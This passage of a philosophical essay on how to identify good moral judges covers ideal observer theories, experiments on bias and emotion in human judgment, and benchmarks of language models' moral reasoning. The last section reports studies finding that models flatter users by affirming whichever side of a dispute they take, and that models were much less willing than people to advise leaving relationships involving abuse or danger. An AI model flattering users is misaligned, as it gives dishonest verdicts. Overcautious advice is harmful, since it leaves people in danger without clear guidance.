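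Disagreement is therefore evidence of error, at least if the question has one correct answer. Whether agreement is evidence of truth depends on how reliable the judges are to begin with. Suppose 11 judges vote on which of two claims is stronger, and each judge independently has a probability *p* of being right. The probability that the majority is right is

the sum, for *k* from 6 to 11, of C(11, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹¹⁻ᵏ,

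where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges out of 11. The table gives the result for three values of *p*, along with how often at least nine of the judges agree and how often those large majorities are right.

| Each judge is right | The majority is right | At least nine agree | Such large majorities are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75% | 12% of cases | 95% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 7% of cases | 50% |
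| 40% of the time | 25% | 12% of cases | 5% |

If judges are slightly better than chance, a vote is considerably more reliable than a single judge, and near-unanimity is excellent evidence that their verdict is right. A vote among judges who are slightly worse than chance is less reliable than a single judge, and near-unanimity is excellent evidence that their verdict is wrong. Both groups reach near-unanimity equally often, so someone who could see only the votes, and had no other way to check the answers, could not tell which group she was looking at.

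Judges who guess agree less often than either of the other groups, so if large majorities kept appearing, she could still infer that the judges were not guessing and that some common cause was pushing them towards the same answers. That cause might be the moral truth or a prejudice.

The calculation also assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose that on three quarters of the questions each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, and that on the remaining quarter a prejudice they all share reduces this to 30 per cent. Each judge is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 11 is now right in about 71 per cent of cases instead of 75. The difference grows with the number of judges. A majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 98 per cent of the time. With the shared prejudice, the figure can never rise above 75 per cent however many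 judges vote, because on a quarter of the questions adding judges makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Language models trained on much the same text might share errors in this way.

Rawls expects "individual predilections" to cancel out once an explication covers many people's judgments on a wide variety of cases. This is reasonable for leanings that differ from judge to judge. If one judge is lenient toward carers and another toward large families, neither leaning will dominate a big enough sample. But a belief that nearly all the judges share, such as that nursing a parent is a daughter's job, will not cancel out. The stability condition makes this problem worse in one respect, because it keeps only the cases on which judges agree, including any on which they all make the same mistake.

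Rawls partly meets this problem by asking for agreement from judges at other times and places, since people with different upbringings are less likely to share a prejudice. But he also wants competent judges to accept principles after open discussion, and hopes their opinions will gradually converge. Discussion can make each judge more reliable by supplying facts and arguments she had missed, but it also makes the judges less independent. Their later agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never met.

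### A standpoint nobody can occupy

Even if all ideal observers would agree, we would still need a way to find out what they would agree on. In *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be* (1994), Sayre-McCord argues that Hume had good reason not to make an ideal observer his standard. People lack the psychology and knowledge to take up such an observer's position, and they cannot begin to anticipate her reactions. Her verdict on someone's character would depend on all its subtle and long-term effects on everybody. People who disagree about those effects would disagree in the same way about her verdict, so appealing to it would not bring them closer to agreement.

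Linda Zagzebski, who bases ethics on the example of admirable people, adds that we can guess an ideal observer's response only as far as we can approach her standpoint, at least in imagination. She thinks anyone can become impartial by trying, but that imagining being omniscient and omnipercipient is much harder. Margaret Urban Walker asks how we could imagine what would stand out as important to a God who sees everything. She also complains that philosophers who appeal to such figures neglect the skills that real people, such as close friends, counsellors and field anthropologists, use to learn what a situation is like for someone else.

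A remark by Brandt, reported by Jaśtal, strengthens the objection. A being who knew everything could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious about what would happen next. Much of human emotional life depends on not knowing, so an omniscient observer might respond to events quite differently from us, even if it were otherwise normal.

### Kawall's defence

Kawall answers these critics in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. He points out that we can predict how a bat will behave without being able to navigate by echoes, and we may likewise be able to predict an ideal observer's reactions without sharing her standpoint. As Stark pointed out, Firth doesn't tell anyone to try to share it either. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child does the right thing if ideal observers would approve, even if he never thinks about them. Someone who wants to know what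 they would approve of can use any method that works, including Walker's skills of attention and conversations with people who notice our prejudices better than we do.

Kawall argues that knowledge does not require certainty, in reply to the worry that we could never be sure of an ideal observer's reactions. He adds that knowledge does not require knowing that one knows, since one would then have to know that one knows that one knows, and so on without end. Kawall relies on *reliabilism*, the view that a true belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot prove that the process is reliable.

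An ideal observer might still react to facts that would never occur to us. Kawall imagines one whose opinion of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He thinks we can ignore this possibility until someone gives a reason to take it seriously. As evidence he cites Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 opened a house in New York for the homeless and others struggling in the Depression. She knew a great deal about poor people's lives, and there is no sign that she considered the movements of distant comets. Kawall sees no reason to think she would have given up her work if she had known more.

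Sometimes the missing facts are relevant and nobody can get them, as when someone lies extremely well about his motives. Kawall says that this reflects human limits, not a flaw in the theory. He would not blame people for what they could not have known. In *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers* (2002), he describes someone who gives another person arsenic that she has good reason to believe is aspirin. She is not to blame, but what she did was not right.

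Kawall also argues that Hume's alternative is no easier to use. Hume's judge has to consider only how a person's character tends to affect the people around him, but this still requires knowing the person's real motives, and for a politician the people around him may be a whole nation. Kawall jokes that Hume's standpoint is more accessible than Firth's in the way that running at 100 kilometres an hour is more accessible than running at 150. This comparison is unfair to Hume in ordinary cases. The siblings' friends can find out fairly well whether the son is usually generous to his family, although none of them could trace every effect of his generosity.

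### Whether the defence assumes reliability

These replies show that, on Firth's theory, people can have moral knowledge if they can reliably predict an ideal observer's reactions. That is enough to answer a critic who says such knowledge is impossible. But Kawall also claims that we *are* reliable in a broad range of ordinary cases, and his evidence for that is much weaker.

Biologists can test their predictions about bats by watching the bats, but nobody can watch an ideal observer. Kawall says that we can justify our belief that she would disapprove of torture on the grounds that it will produce a negative attitude in her, "just as it does in us". This assumes that her reactions resemble ours, which Sayre-McCord and Zagzebski doubted. A thoughtful Athenian could have used the same reasoning to predict that an ideal observer would accept slavery.

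Kawall's appeal to good character has a similar problem. He thinks that people who are well informed and "of sufficiently good character" can anticipate an ideal observer's reactions, and that the rest of us can learn from them. To identify Dorothy Day as such a person, we have to judge that her work was admirable, and so rely on our own moral judgment before we have shown that it is reliable. This is less of a problem for Kawall's own version of the theory, which defines the observer as virtuous, but he admits that it needs an independent account of the virtues. Firth's observer need not be virtuous, so Day's example is weaker evidence of how that observer would react.

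A better argument for Kawall's conclusion does not assume that anyone's moral judgments are correct. Firth's observer is a normal human being with more knowledge, more imagination and fewer biases. Most of us are normal human beings too, and can become slightly more like this observer. A neighbour who condemned the son for staying away from his mother can check whether she still condemns him after learning that his mother had asked him not to come. If her opinion stops changing as she learns more, she has some inductive evidence that it would survive further information. On the constitutive reading, this is also evidence that her opinion is correct.

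The argument has two weak points. First, learning a few more facts is a very small step towards knowing all of them, and if Brandt is right about surprise and anxiety, an observer who knows them all may have feelings unlike ours. Second, each person is extrapolating from her own reactions. If ideal observers with different temperaments would disagree, the neighbour learns at most how an observer with her temperament would react, but Firth's theory depends on how all of them would react. So she can use her own settled opinion to predict their verdict only if she has reason to think that ideal observers would agree.

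### Judges one can ask

Rawls largely avoids the problem of knowing the judges' verdicts because his competent judges are real people. The siblings can ask the family friend what she thinks, and they can find out whether she was angry, stood to gain or had heard only one side. It is harder to check that her judgment is stable, since that takes evidence about many other judges, but such evidence could exist.

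But the friend's answer gives the siblings less authority than an ideal observer's would. On Firth's theory, an ideal observer's verdict could not be mistaken, whereas the friend may have missed something about the roof, or may share an assumption about daughters with everyone else the siblings could have asked. To rule out such mistakes by definition, one would have to say that whatever competent judges agree on is right, and then slavery would have been right in any period when they all accepted it. If their agreement is only evidence of what is right, its weight depends on how reliable the judges are, which Rawls's conditions do not establish.

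Ben-Moshe looks for a standard between the two. He thinks it is unclear how we could know the reactions of Firth's observer, and he doubts some of Kawall's replies but does not argue against them. He concedes that in complicated cases, such as a difficult political decision, even his own spectator may need more information than any human could take in.

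## What experiments on people show about impartiality, emotion and expertise

Because Rawls's judges are real people, researchers can vary some of his conditions in a laboratory and see how judgments change. They can give someone a stake in a dispute, expose her to a foul smell, or recruit people with years of training in ethics. To say that judgments have improved, researchers also need a standard of better judgment, and experiments use very different ones.

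### Taking a side before reading the case

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, paired graduate students to negotiate a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist wanted $100,000 from a car driver. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas. Each then estimated what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement, and guessed what a real judge had awarded based on the same pages. According to Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a one-dollar bonus. The pair had half an hour to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

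Half of the pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the testimony. The others learned it only after they had written down their estimates. Konow (2005), in *Blind Spots*, reports the average estimates as shares of the $100,000, which come to these amounts:

| | Plaintiffs who knew their side | Defendants who knew their side | Future plaintiffs | Future defendants |
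|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair settlement | $40,700 | $20,900 | $24,700 | $31,000 |
| Guess at the judge's award | $42,500 | $23,900 | $29,300 | $36,200 |

Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 72 per cent settled, against 94 per cent of the others.

The guesses are the more useful result because they have a known correct answer, so we can see the errors without deciding what the motorcyclist deserved. Plaintiffs who knew their side guessed about $12,000 too high on average, and defendants almost $7,000 too low, although both earned money for accuracy. So having a stake distorts what people believe about a matter of fact, which is good evidence for Rawls's rule that a judge must not stand to gain.

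Having a stake pushed plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses apart but hardly changed their combined average, which was about $33,200 when they knew their sides and $32,800 when they did not. Removing the stake therefore matters most to someone who has to rely on a single judge, as the siblings would. The correct answer here is only what one judge awarded. If he had been prejudiced against motorcyclists, the best guesser would have been someone who shared his prejudice or allowed for it.

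The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their side first. But the difference was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still consider the replication successful, partly because people's tendency to weigh legal arguments in their own favour accounted for the whole effect of knowing their side.

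Konow describes another weak result, from an experiment by Simon Gächter and Arno Riedl in which pairs took a general knowledge quiz and then bargained over money. The researchers had told everyone that in the past the better scorer received twice as much as the other. On average, the share that winners considered fair for the winner was only 2.4 percentage points larger than the share losers did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Konow concludes that views of fairness are more self-serving when the facts are ambiguous and less so when people have an independent estimate of fair shares. The siblings have no such estimate to help them weigh six years of nursing, a roof and three children, so having a stake is likely to distort their judgment.

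### Knowing one's own bias

Rawls wanted a reasonable judge to know her own leanings and try to allow for them. Babcock and Loewenstein tested a simple version of this by telling bargainers about the self-serving bias before they negotiated. The warning made no difference. The bargainers expected their opponents to show the bias but apparently thought themselves immune. Writing an essay in favour of the opponent's case did not help either, which suggests that arguing from the other side may not make a person with a stake fair.

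Another exercise, listing the weaknesses in one's own case, worked much better. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students and asked half of them to make such a list. Without the list, plaintiffs' guesses at the judge's award exceeded defendants' by about $21,800 on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap was about $4,700 and 4 per cent failed to settle. This supports a different part of Rawls's description, that a reasonable person looks for reasons against an option as well as for it. However, the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The experiment also measured agreement between the two sides, which is valuable to people who want to avoid a trial but is not the same as fairness.

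### Spectators who have nothing to gain

Konow ran an experiment closer to the siblings' situation, in which a third person divided the money. Pairs of participants earned 50 cents for each letter they prepared for a mailing. Then either one of the pair or an outsider on a fixed fee divided their joint earnings. Konow took a fair division to be proportional to the work each had done. The outsiders kept very close to this, giving one group an average of 49.4 per cent of the money for 49.1 per cent of the work. Participants who divided the money themselves took 64.4 per cent of it for 51.6 per cent of the work. The outsiders' divisions also varied less.

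In another version, both members of a pair prepared the same number of letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one of them with more money per letter. Konow now counted an equal split as fair. Outsiders gave 50.8 per cent to one group, while the favoured participants took 59.2 per cent for themselves. When these participants then divided money between two strangers in the same position, they gave the favoured stranger 55.8 per cent, although they had nothing to gain. Konow infers that about 60 per cent of their earlier unfairness came from having persuaded themselves that the person with the higher rate deserved more, and the rest from plain selfishness.

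If he is right, a stake can keep distorting someone's judgment after it is gone. The daughter might be a poor judge of another family's inheritance for years after her own dispute. But Konow counts the outsiders as unbiased partly because they followed the principle he considers fair. Someone who thought the slower worker needed the money more would say the outsiders had all made the same mistake.

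### Deciding without knowing who you are

Researchers can ask people to imagine that they do not know which person in a case they are, instead of finding someone with no stake in it. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman reported seven experiments on more than 6,000 people. One used the footbridge case, in which pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley would stop it from killing five others. Participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want to happen. Their chance of surviving would be five in six if someone pushed the man and one in six otherwise. They later judged the ordinary version of the case, and were more likely to approve of pushing him than people who had not done the exercise. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts towards the greater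 overall benefit in a medical dilemma, a policy for driverless cars and a real choice between charities.

The exercise removes one kind of partiality, but whether it improves people's judgments depends on what else it removes. A critic of utilitarianism thinks that the man on the bridge has a claim against being used to stop a trolley. People who imagine an equal chance of being each person treat being that man as one possible outcome of a gamble. The critic will say that this hides a morally relevant fact, his claim. Huang and colleagues' results cannot show that she is wrong, because they measure only how much the exercise changes people's judgments.

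Not knowing their own position can also lead people to favor the worst off over the greatest total. In the experiments in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who did not know their own position in the group chose to help the worst-off member more often than those who did, even though another principle would have produced more overall. These results are compatible with the footbridge results, because in the footbridge case somebody dies whatever happens, so protecting the worst off and saving the most people do not clearly conflict. For the same reason, the footbridge results are not evidence for utilitarianism over its rivals, even for someone who trusts the veil completely.

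Konow thinks that experiments favour informed outsiders over Rawls's veil, since his outsiders knew all about the work and still divided the money impartially. He also reviews experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues in which information alone did not make people impartial. Two people bargained over lottery tickets, one hoping to win $20 and the other $5. When only the $20 player knew both prizes, they divided the tickets about as they did when neither knew. When the $5 player knew both, the division moved significantly towards equal expected winnings. Information apparently made the outcome fairer only when the player who could use it to complain had it. So Konow's outsiders have the advantage of being informed and having no reason to ignore what they know.

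### Feelings that have nothing to do with the case

Disgust at something unrelated to a wrongdoing should presumably not affect how harshly a judge condemns it. In a typical experiment on this *incidental disgust*, researchers expose people to something disgusting, such as a foul smell or a bitter drink, and ask them to rate an unrelated wrongdoing. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin 2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this type. Disgust made moral judgments harsher by about 0.11 of a standard deviation, a very small amount. Journals tend to favor positive results, and when Landy and Goodwin corrected for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They add that flaws in many of the experiments make even 0.11 an upper bound.

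Hardly anyone would dispute the standard in these studies, which is that a smell in the room has no bearing on whether a theft was wrong. A judge is right to ignore the smell, but the results suggest that she would judge much the same if she didn't try to, so the evidence that this safeguard improves moral judgment is weak.

Experiments with a bitter drink don't test anger like the uncle's, which is directed at the son over something he did, so they don't rule out that some emotions distort moral judgment. Firth's dispassionate observer lacks only emotions directed at particular individuals, so his condition covers the uncle's anger but not disgust at a smell.

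People's moral judgments are more closely related to their lasting traits than to their passing feelings. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily someone feels disgust and how harshly they judge. That accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in their judgments. The four studies in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* indicate that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts moral judgments, and that people who are easily disgusted also give more extreme evaluations of things that have nothing to do with morality.

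These correlations do not show that the sensitivity causes the harshness. If it does, rest and quiet will not remove its influence, because it is part of the judge's temperament. That would be a practical example, for Firth's theory, of two observers who are both normal and still react differently.

### Patients with weaker emotional responses

Some philosophers would go further and remove emotion from moral judgment altogether. The nearest thing to a test of this idea comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps to connect decisions with feelings. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared how six such patients, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people judged a series of dilemmas. The six patients were more willing than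 the others to approve of directly killing one person to save several, as in the footbridge case.

Later studies support this. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that such patients usually answer as other people do unless a dilemma involves seriously hurting someone with one's own hands. In those cases they also decide faster and sweat less, a sign of a weaker emotional response. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who react less strongly to these dilemmas are also more likely to endorse the harm.

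A utilitarian could say that the injury removed a squeamishness that keeps the rest of us from seeing that five lives matter more than one, while a critic could say that the patients no longer notice something terrible about pushing a man to his death. Koenigs and colleagues' data fit both descriptions. The study had no standard for deciding which group judged better, and it used "utilitarian" only as a label for one of the answers.

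Other findings about the same patients make the utilitarian's interpretation less attractive. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who only calculated would accept a small offer, since it is better than nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that these patients refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, so the injury doesn't make them decide by calm calculation.

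These patients also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions. Suppose a man puts what he believes is poison in a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Judged by outcome alone, this is no worse than sweetening the coffee. Almost everyone else thinks he did something very wrong, and a utilitarian also has reason to condemn such attempts, because people who make them usually do harm in the end. The patients do seem to judge worse in this case, but we can say so only by relying on the common conviction that attempted murder is wrong.

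### What empathy might add

One could argue from these patients that feelings supply moral information. Firth wanted a judge to imagine vividly so that he would give weight to the harms he knew about. Perhaps imagination does this by producing an emotional response, and without it the harm may count for less than it should. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* offers some support from people without brain damage. Those who have difficulty identifying their own feelings also show less concern for the victim in a dilemma and are more willing to sacrifice him.

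But a judge learns only about the victim from empathizing with him. The man on the bridge is easy to picture, while the five people on the track are usually just a number. A judge who empathizes only with the man may understand his side better without learning how to compare it with theirs.

McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to imagine scenes in detail. These patients reacted more strongly to the dilemmas than healthy people did and approved of sacrificing one person less often. They said they went by emotional instinct. Healthy participants also disliked the idea of doing harm, but they said they pictured the consequences and reconsidered the benefits. Vividly imagining everyone involved may therefore change a verdict that rests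 on feeling for one of them. This fits Firth's requirement that the observer imagine all the experiences at once.

We can't safely infer much about normal judges from either group. Brain injuries rarely affect only one ability, and Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, note that researchers have not established what the ventromedial region contributes to these decisions. Still, the findings do not support removing all emotion. They fit better with Firth's narrower condition, although no experiment has included a person who meets it.

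### Do philosophers judge better?

Professional philosophers should have some advantages as moral judges. They practise finding arguments on both sides, and many have thought about the standard dilemmas for years. They also do well at some tasks with checkable answers, such as short arithmetic problems that people often get wrong by answering too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked whether this training keeps the order and wording of cases from influencing philosophers' moral judgments.

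Researchers recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, about a fifth of them professors who specialized in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated two runaway-boxcar cases on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In one, throwing a switch diverts the boxcar from five people to one. In the other, the agent saves five people by either pushing a man in front of the boxcar or dropping him there through a trapdoor. Half of the participants saw the switch case first.

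Participants also chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. Some participants read the same choice described in terms of how many would die. People tend to prefer the certain programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case.

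Order and wording influenced the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. The waiting period did not reduce the effects, and they were no smaller among people who said they knew the problems, had a stable opinion about them beforehand, or were experts on these specific issues. In an earlier study (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases could also change which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, though only for some principles. This poses a difficulty for a method that uses judgments about cases to test principles.

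Schwitzgebel and Cushman count an influence as a bias if philosophers would presumably not accept it as legitimate on reflection. If seeing the push and switch cases in either order had taught people what they needed to know, everyone would have ended up with the same view. They did not, which counts against the objection that seeing the push first might teach someone something about the switch.

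A better reply is that Rawls would have excluded these cases anyway, because they are imaginary. Fifteen seconds is also much less than the month the family friend might spend thinking about the house. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting philosophers' quick judgments about the boxcar cases, but weaker evidence about what they would say after hearing both siblings.

The best evidence in the philosophers' favour comes from Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann, who tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some affected the ethicists too, but in some cases the ethicists did slightly better than laypeople. In Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann accept that other studies have confirmed Schwitzgebel and Cushman's findings on order effects. So training may help with particular mistakes without making anyone a better judge in general.

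Expertise does not seem to remove the influence of personality either. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) found in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* that even people with verified expertise on free will gave answers that varied with their personality. More extraverted people were more likely to think that someone can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

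### A minimum of error

Wording effects can prove that people make mistakes even if nobody knows the right answer. Let *p* be the share of people who choose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and *q* the share who choose it when they read about deaths. If one programme is right and the other wrong, the average share of wrong answers over the two wordings is at least

|*p* − *q*| / 2.

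Suppose that 70 per cent choose the certain programme under one wording and 30 per cent under the other. Then at least 20 per cent of the answers must be wrong, whichever programme is right. (Someone might deny that either is wrong, since each saves 200 people on average. A person who thinks them equally good can let the wording decide without making a moral mistake.)

Suppose that training removes the effect completely, and everyone chooses the certain programme under both wordings. The formula then gives a minimum error rate of zero, because consistent answers don't prove that anyone is wrong. But if the gamble is the right choice, every answer is now wrong, whereas only half were before the training.

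The same is true of Konow's outsiders and of bargainers who list the weaknesses in their case. They agree with each other more than people with a stake do, which removes one reason to distrust them. But a researcher could check how often they are right about what is fair only against standards such as a real judge's award, a proportional split or the majority view of thoughtful people. Each of these is somebody's moral judgment, so the researcher would face the calibration problem again.

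Researchers also need a moral judgment to decide which influences to remove. People judge a harm more severely when the agent pushes the victim with his own hands, and experiments can measure this effect as precisely as the effect of question order. Nobody defends question order as a reason for condemning an act, but some people think physical contact makes a killing worse. If they are right, a judge who ignored contact would judge the push and trapdoor cases more consistently but less accurately.

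## How far language models meet the conditions

People remember cases they have judged, which limits how often researchers can retest them. Researchers can give a language model the same case thousands of times, changing one detail each time, so they can test some of the conditions on a good judge more thoroughly in models than in people. But they still need a standard for calling one answer better than another, and most have used one that Rawls ruled out.

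### Scoring a model by its verdicts

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with reference answers from sources such as crowdworkers or experts.

Suppose a test of this kind includes the dispute over the mother's house, and a model is marked correct if it gives the daughter the larger share, as the answer key does. If the daughter then cites the model's high score as a reason to trust its verdict, she is relying on the opinion of whoever wrote the key. Rawls wanted to avoid this circularity when he refused to define competent judges by the judgments they make.

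A model can also score highly despite a poor grasp of the subject. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

Majority opinion may not even provide a consistent answer key. Suppose three raters agree that the daughter should get the house if and only if her mother promised it to her and such promises are binding.

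| | Did the mother promise? | Are such promises binding? | Should the daughter get the house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. Snoswell and colleagues cite Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on this problem as one reason not to treat a crowd's combined judgments as the truth.

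### Noticing what matters

Language models have far more general knowledge than Rawls required of a competent judge, but they might still fail to pick out the facts that matter from a long description of a situation. Kilov and colleagues tested this in six models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3. The models and a group of lay people read short moral problems, listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information that would help. Several hundred other people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them.

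The first experiment used 12 problems from published studies, which contain little irrelevant detail. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four. The second experiment used 12 new problems that avoided morally loaded words and hid the relevant features among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant features in these problems.

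Kilov and colleagues report these results as a score β for each model, with lay people at zero. The chance that a rater prefers the model's answer to a lay person's is

*e*^β / (1 + *e*^β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest deficit. Its score for finding relevant features was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second, so its chance of winning a comparison fell from about 53 per cent to 41 per cent. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers selected the best human answer to each problem. The second experiment also included professional philosophers, and the raters did not significantly prefer the philosophers' answers to the lay people's.

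Newer results suggest that leading models no longer have this weakness. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes a follow-up with 1,000 cases. His group asked models to list the relevant features of each case, then added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat transcript or deliberate distractions, and asked again. The two lists largely agreed, except for a very small model, which the additions badly confused. Lazar concludes that models now identify the relevant features of written cases better than people do, including philosophers. Agreement between the lists cannot establish this by itself, because a model could overlook the same feature both times.

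Finding out what a model overlooks requires someone's account of what matters. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how models reason about 1,000 moral problems. A criterion might require the model to identify a particular consideration, explain how two considerations interact, or avoid harmful advice. A model scores 100 only if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. To check that the criteria did not favour one verdict, two groups of experts wrote good arguments for opposite answers to the same 30 problems. The two sets of arguments scored 53 and 55 on average, not a significant difference. This test comes much closer to satisfying Rawls's rule, although the experts still had to decide which considerations were relevant.

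The best models of 2025 scored between 60 and 70, which *MOREBENCH* presents as a sign that they lack moral reasoning ability. Lazar replies that such a score means little without a human score for comparison. The experts' own arguments provide a rough comparison, which suggests that the models did fairly well. But the experts wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. When Lazar's group gave models the experts' original task of writing criteria, the models scored as high as 89, and their criteria were less ambiguous than the experts'. Lazar considers reasoning about a single written case "either solved or solvable".

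This success may not carry over to situations that nobody has written down. Whoever writes a short account of the house dispute has already selected the details that matter, mentioning the roof and leaving out the curtains. Lazar accepts this point, and his group has labelled 190 first-person video clips to test whether models can notice what matters without that selection. He has not yet drawn firm conclusions about how well they do.

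### Impartiality and the person asking

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to rate their agreement with nine statements from a psychological questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the statements express *impartial beneficence*, the view that people should do as much good as they can for everyone, even if this requires sacrifices from them. One example is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if it could greatly help others. The other four express willingness to accept *instrumental harm*, which means harming some people to help a greater number. The table gives average agreement for lay people and six of the models.

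| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm. Their claim about impartial beneficence fits the small models much better than the large ones. GPT-4 agreed with impartial beneficence about as much as lay people did, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed less. These models are all several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

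Even if given to current models, the questionnaire would not test whether a model is impartial in the sense Firth and Rawls cared about. A judge with nothing to gain may still think people are entitled to keep their money. Agreeing with the questionnaire's statements expresses a moral opinion, and counting that opinion as evidence that a model is a good judge would again define good judges by their verdicts.

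A better test is to let each side of a dispute describe it to the model. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 with a benchmark called ELEPHANT. According to van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), they found that models tend to protect users' self-image and to affirm whichever side of a moral conflict the user takes. Such a model might tell the daughter that she deserves more than half of the house, and then tell the son that he does. As with the siblings' own claims, at least one of these answers must be wrong if the question has a correct answer.

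Van Nuenen's own study shows that models do not simply encourage whatever the user wants. He compared advice from four inexpensive models with the most popular human replies to 11,565 posts on a Reddit forum about relationships. The models used terms such as "red flags" about as often as people did, but were much less likely to tell the user to act. The difference was largest where the human commenters agreed most. On 153 posts, many about abuse or danger, at least 70 per cent of the comments favoured leaving. The models recommended leaving about half as often as people did on these posts.

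Van Nuenen argues that uncertainty cannot explain the models' caution, since they were cautious even in the clearest cases. One could reply that Rawls would have wanted the judge to hear the other partner too. The commenters' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had all read the same one-sided account. But a model that was cautious for this reason should also be cautious about validating the user's account, and these models used more validating language than people did. Waiting to hear the other side could also do serious harm when a user is in danger.

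### Stability and agreement

Firth's observer always reacts in the same way to the same act, however someone describes it. Delphi, the system trained on crowdworkers' judgments, changed its verdict with the wording. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that it condemned torturing a cat in secret but accepted torturing one "if others don't see it". Delphi also accepted genocide if it created jobs.

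Delphi was an early system, but researchers have found related problems in general-purpose language models. UAB Reporter (2026), a news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

A model can also give stable answers that do not fit together. Lazar and two colleagues tested this with sets of seven statements that differ only in how much of some good or bad thing they describe. Imagine statements about saving one life, two lives, and so on up to seven. Researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between each of these and some unrelated benefit. If *w*(*n*) is the share of choices in which the model prefers saving *n* lives, then a coherent model should satisfy

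*w*(1) ≤ *w*(2) ≤ … ≤ *w*(7).

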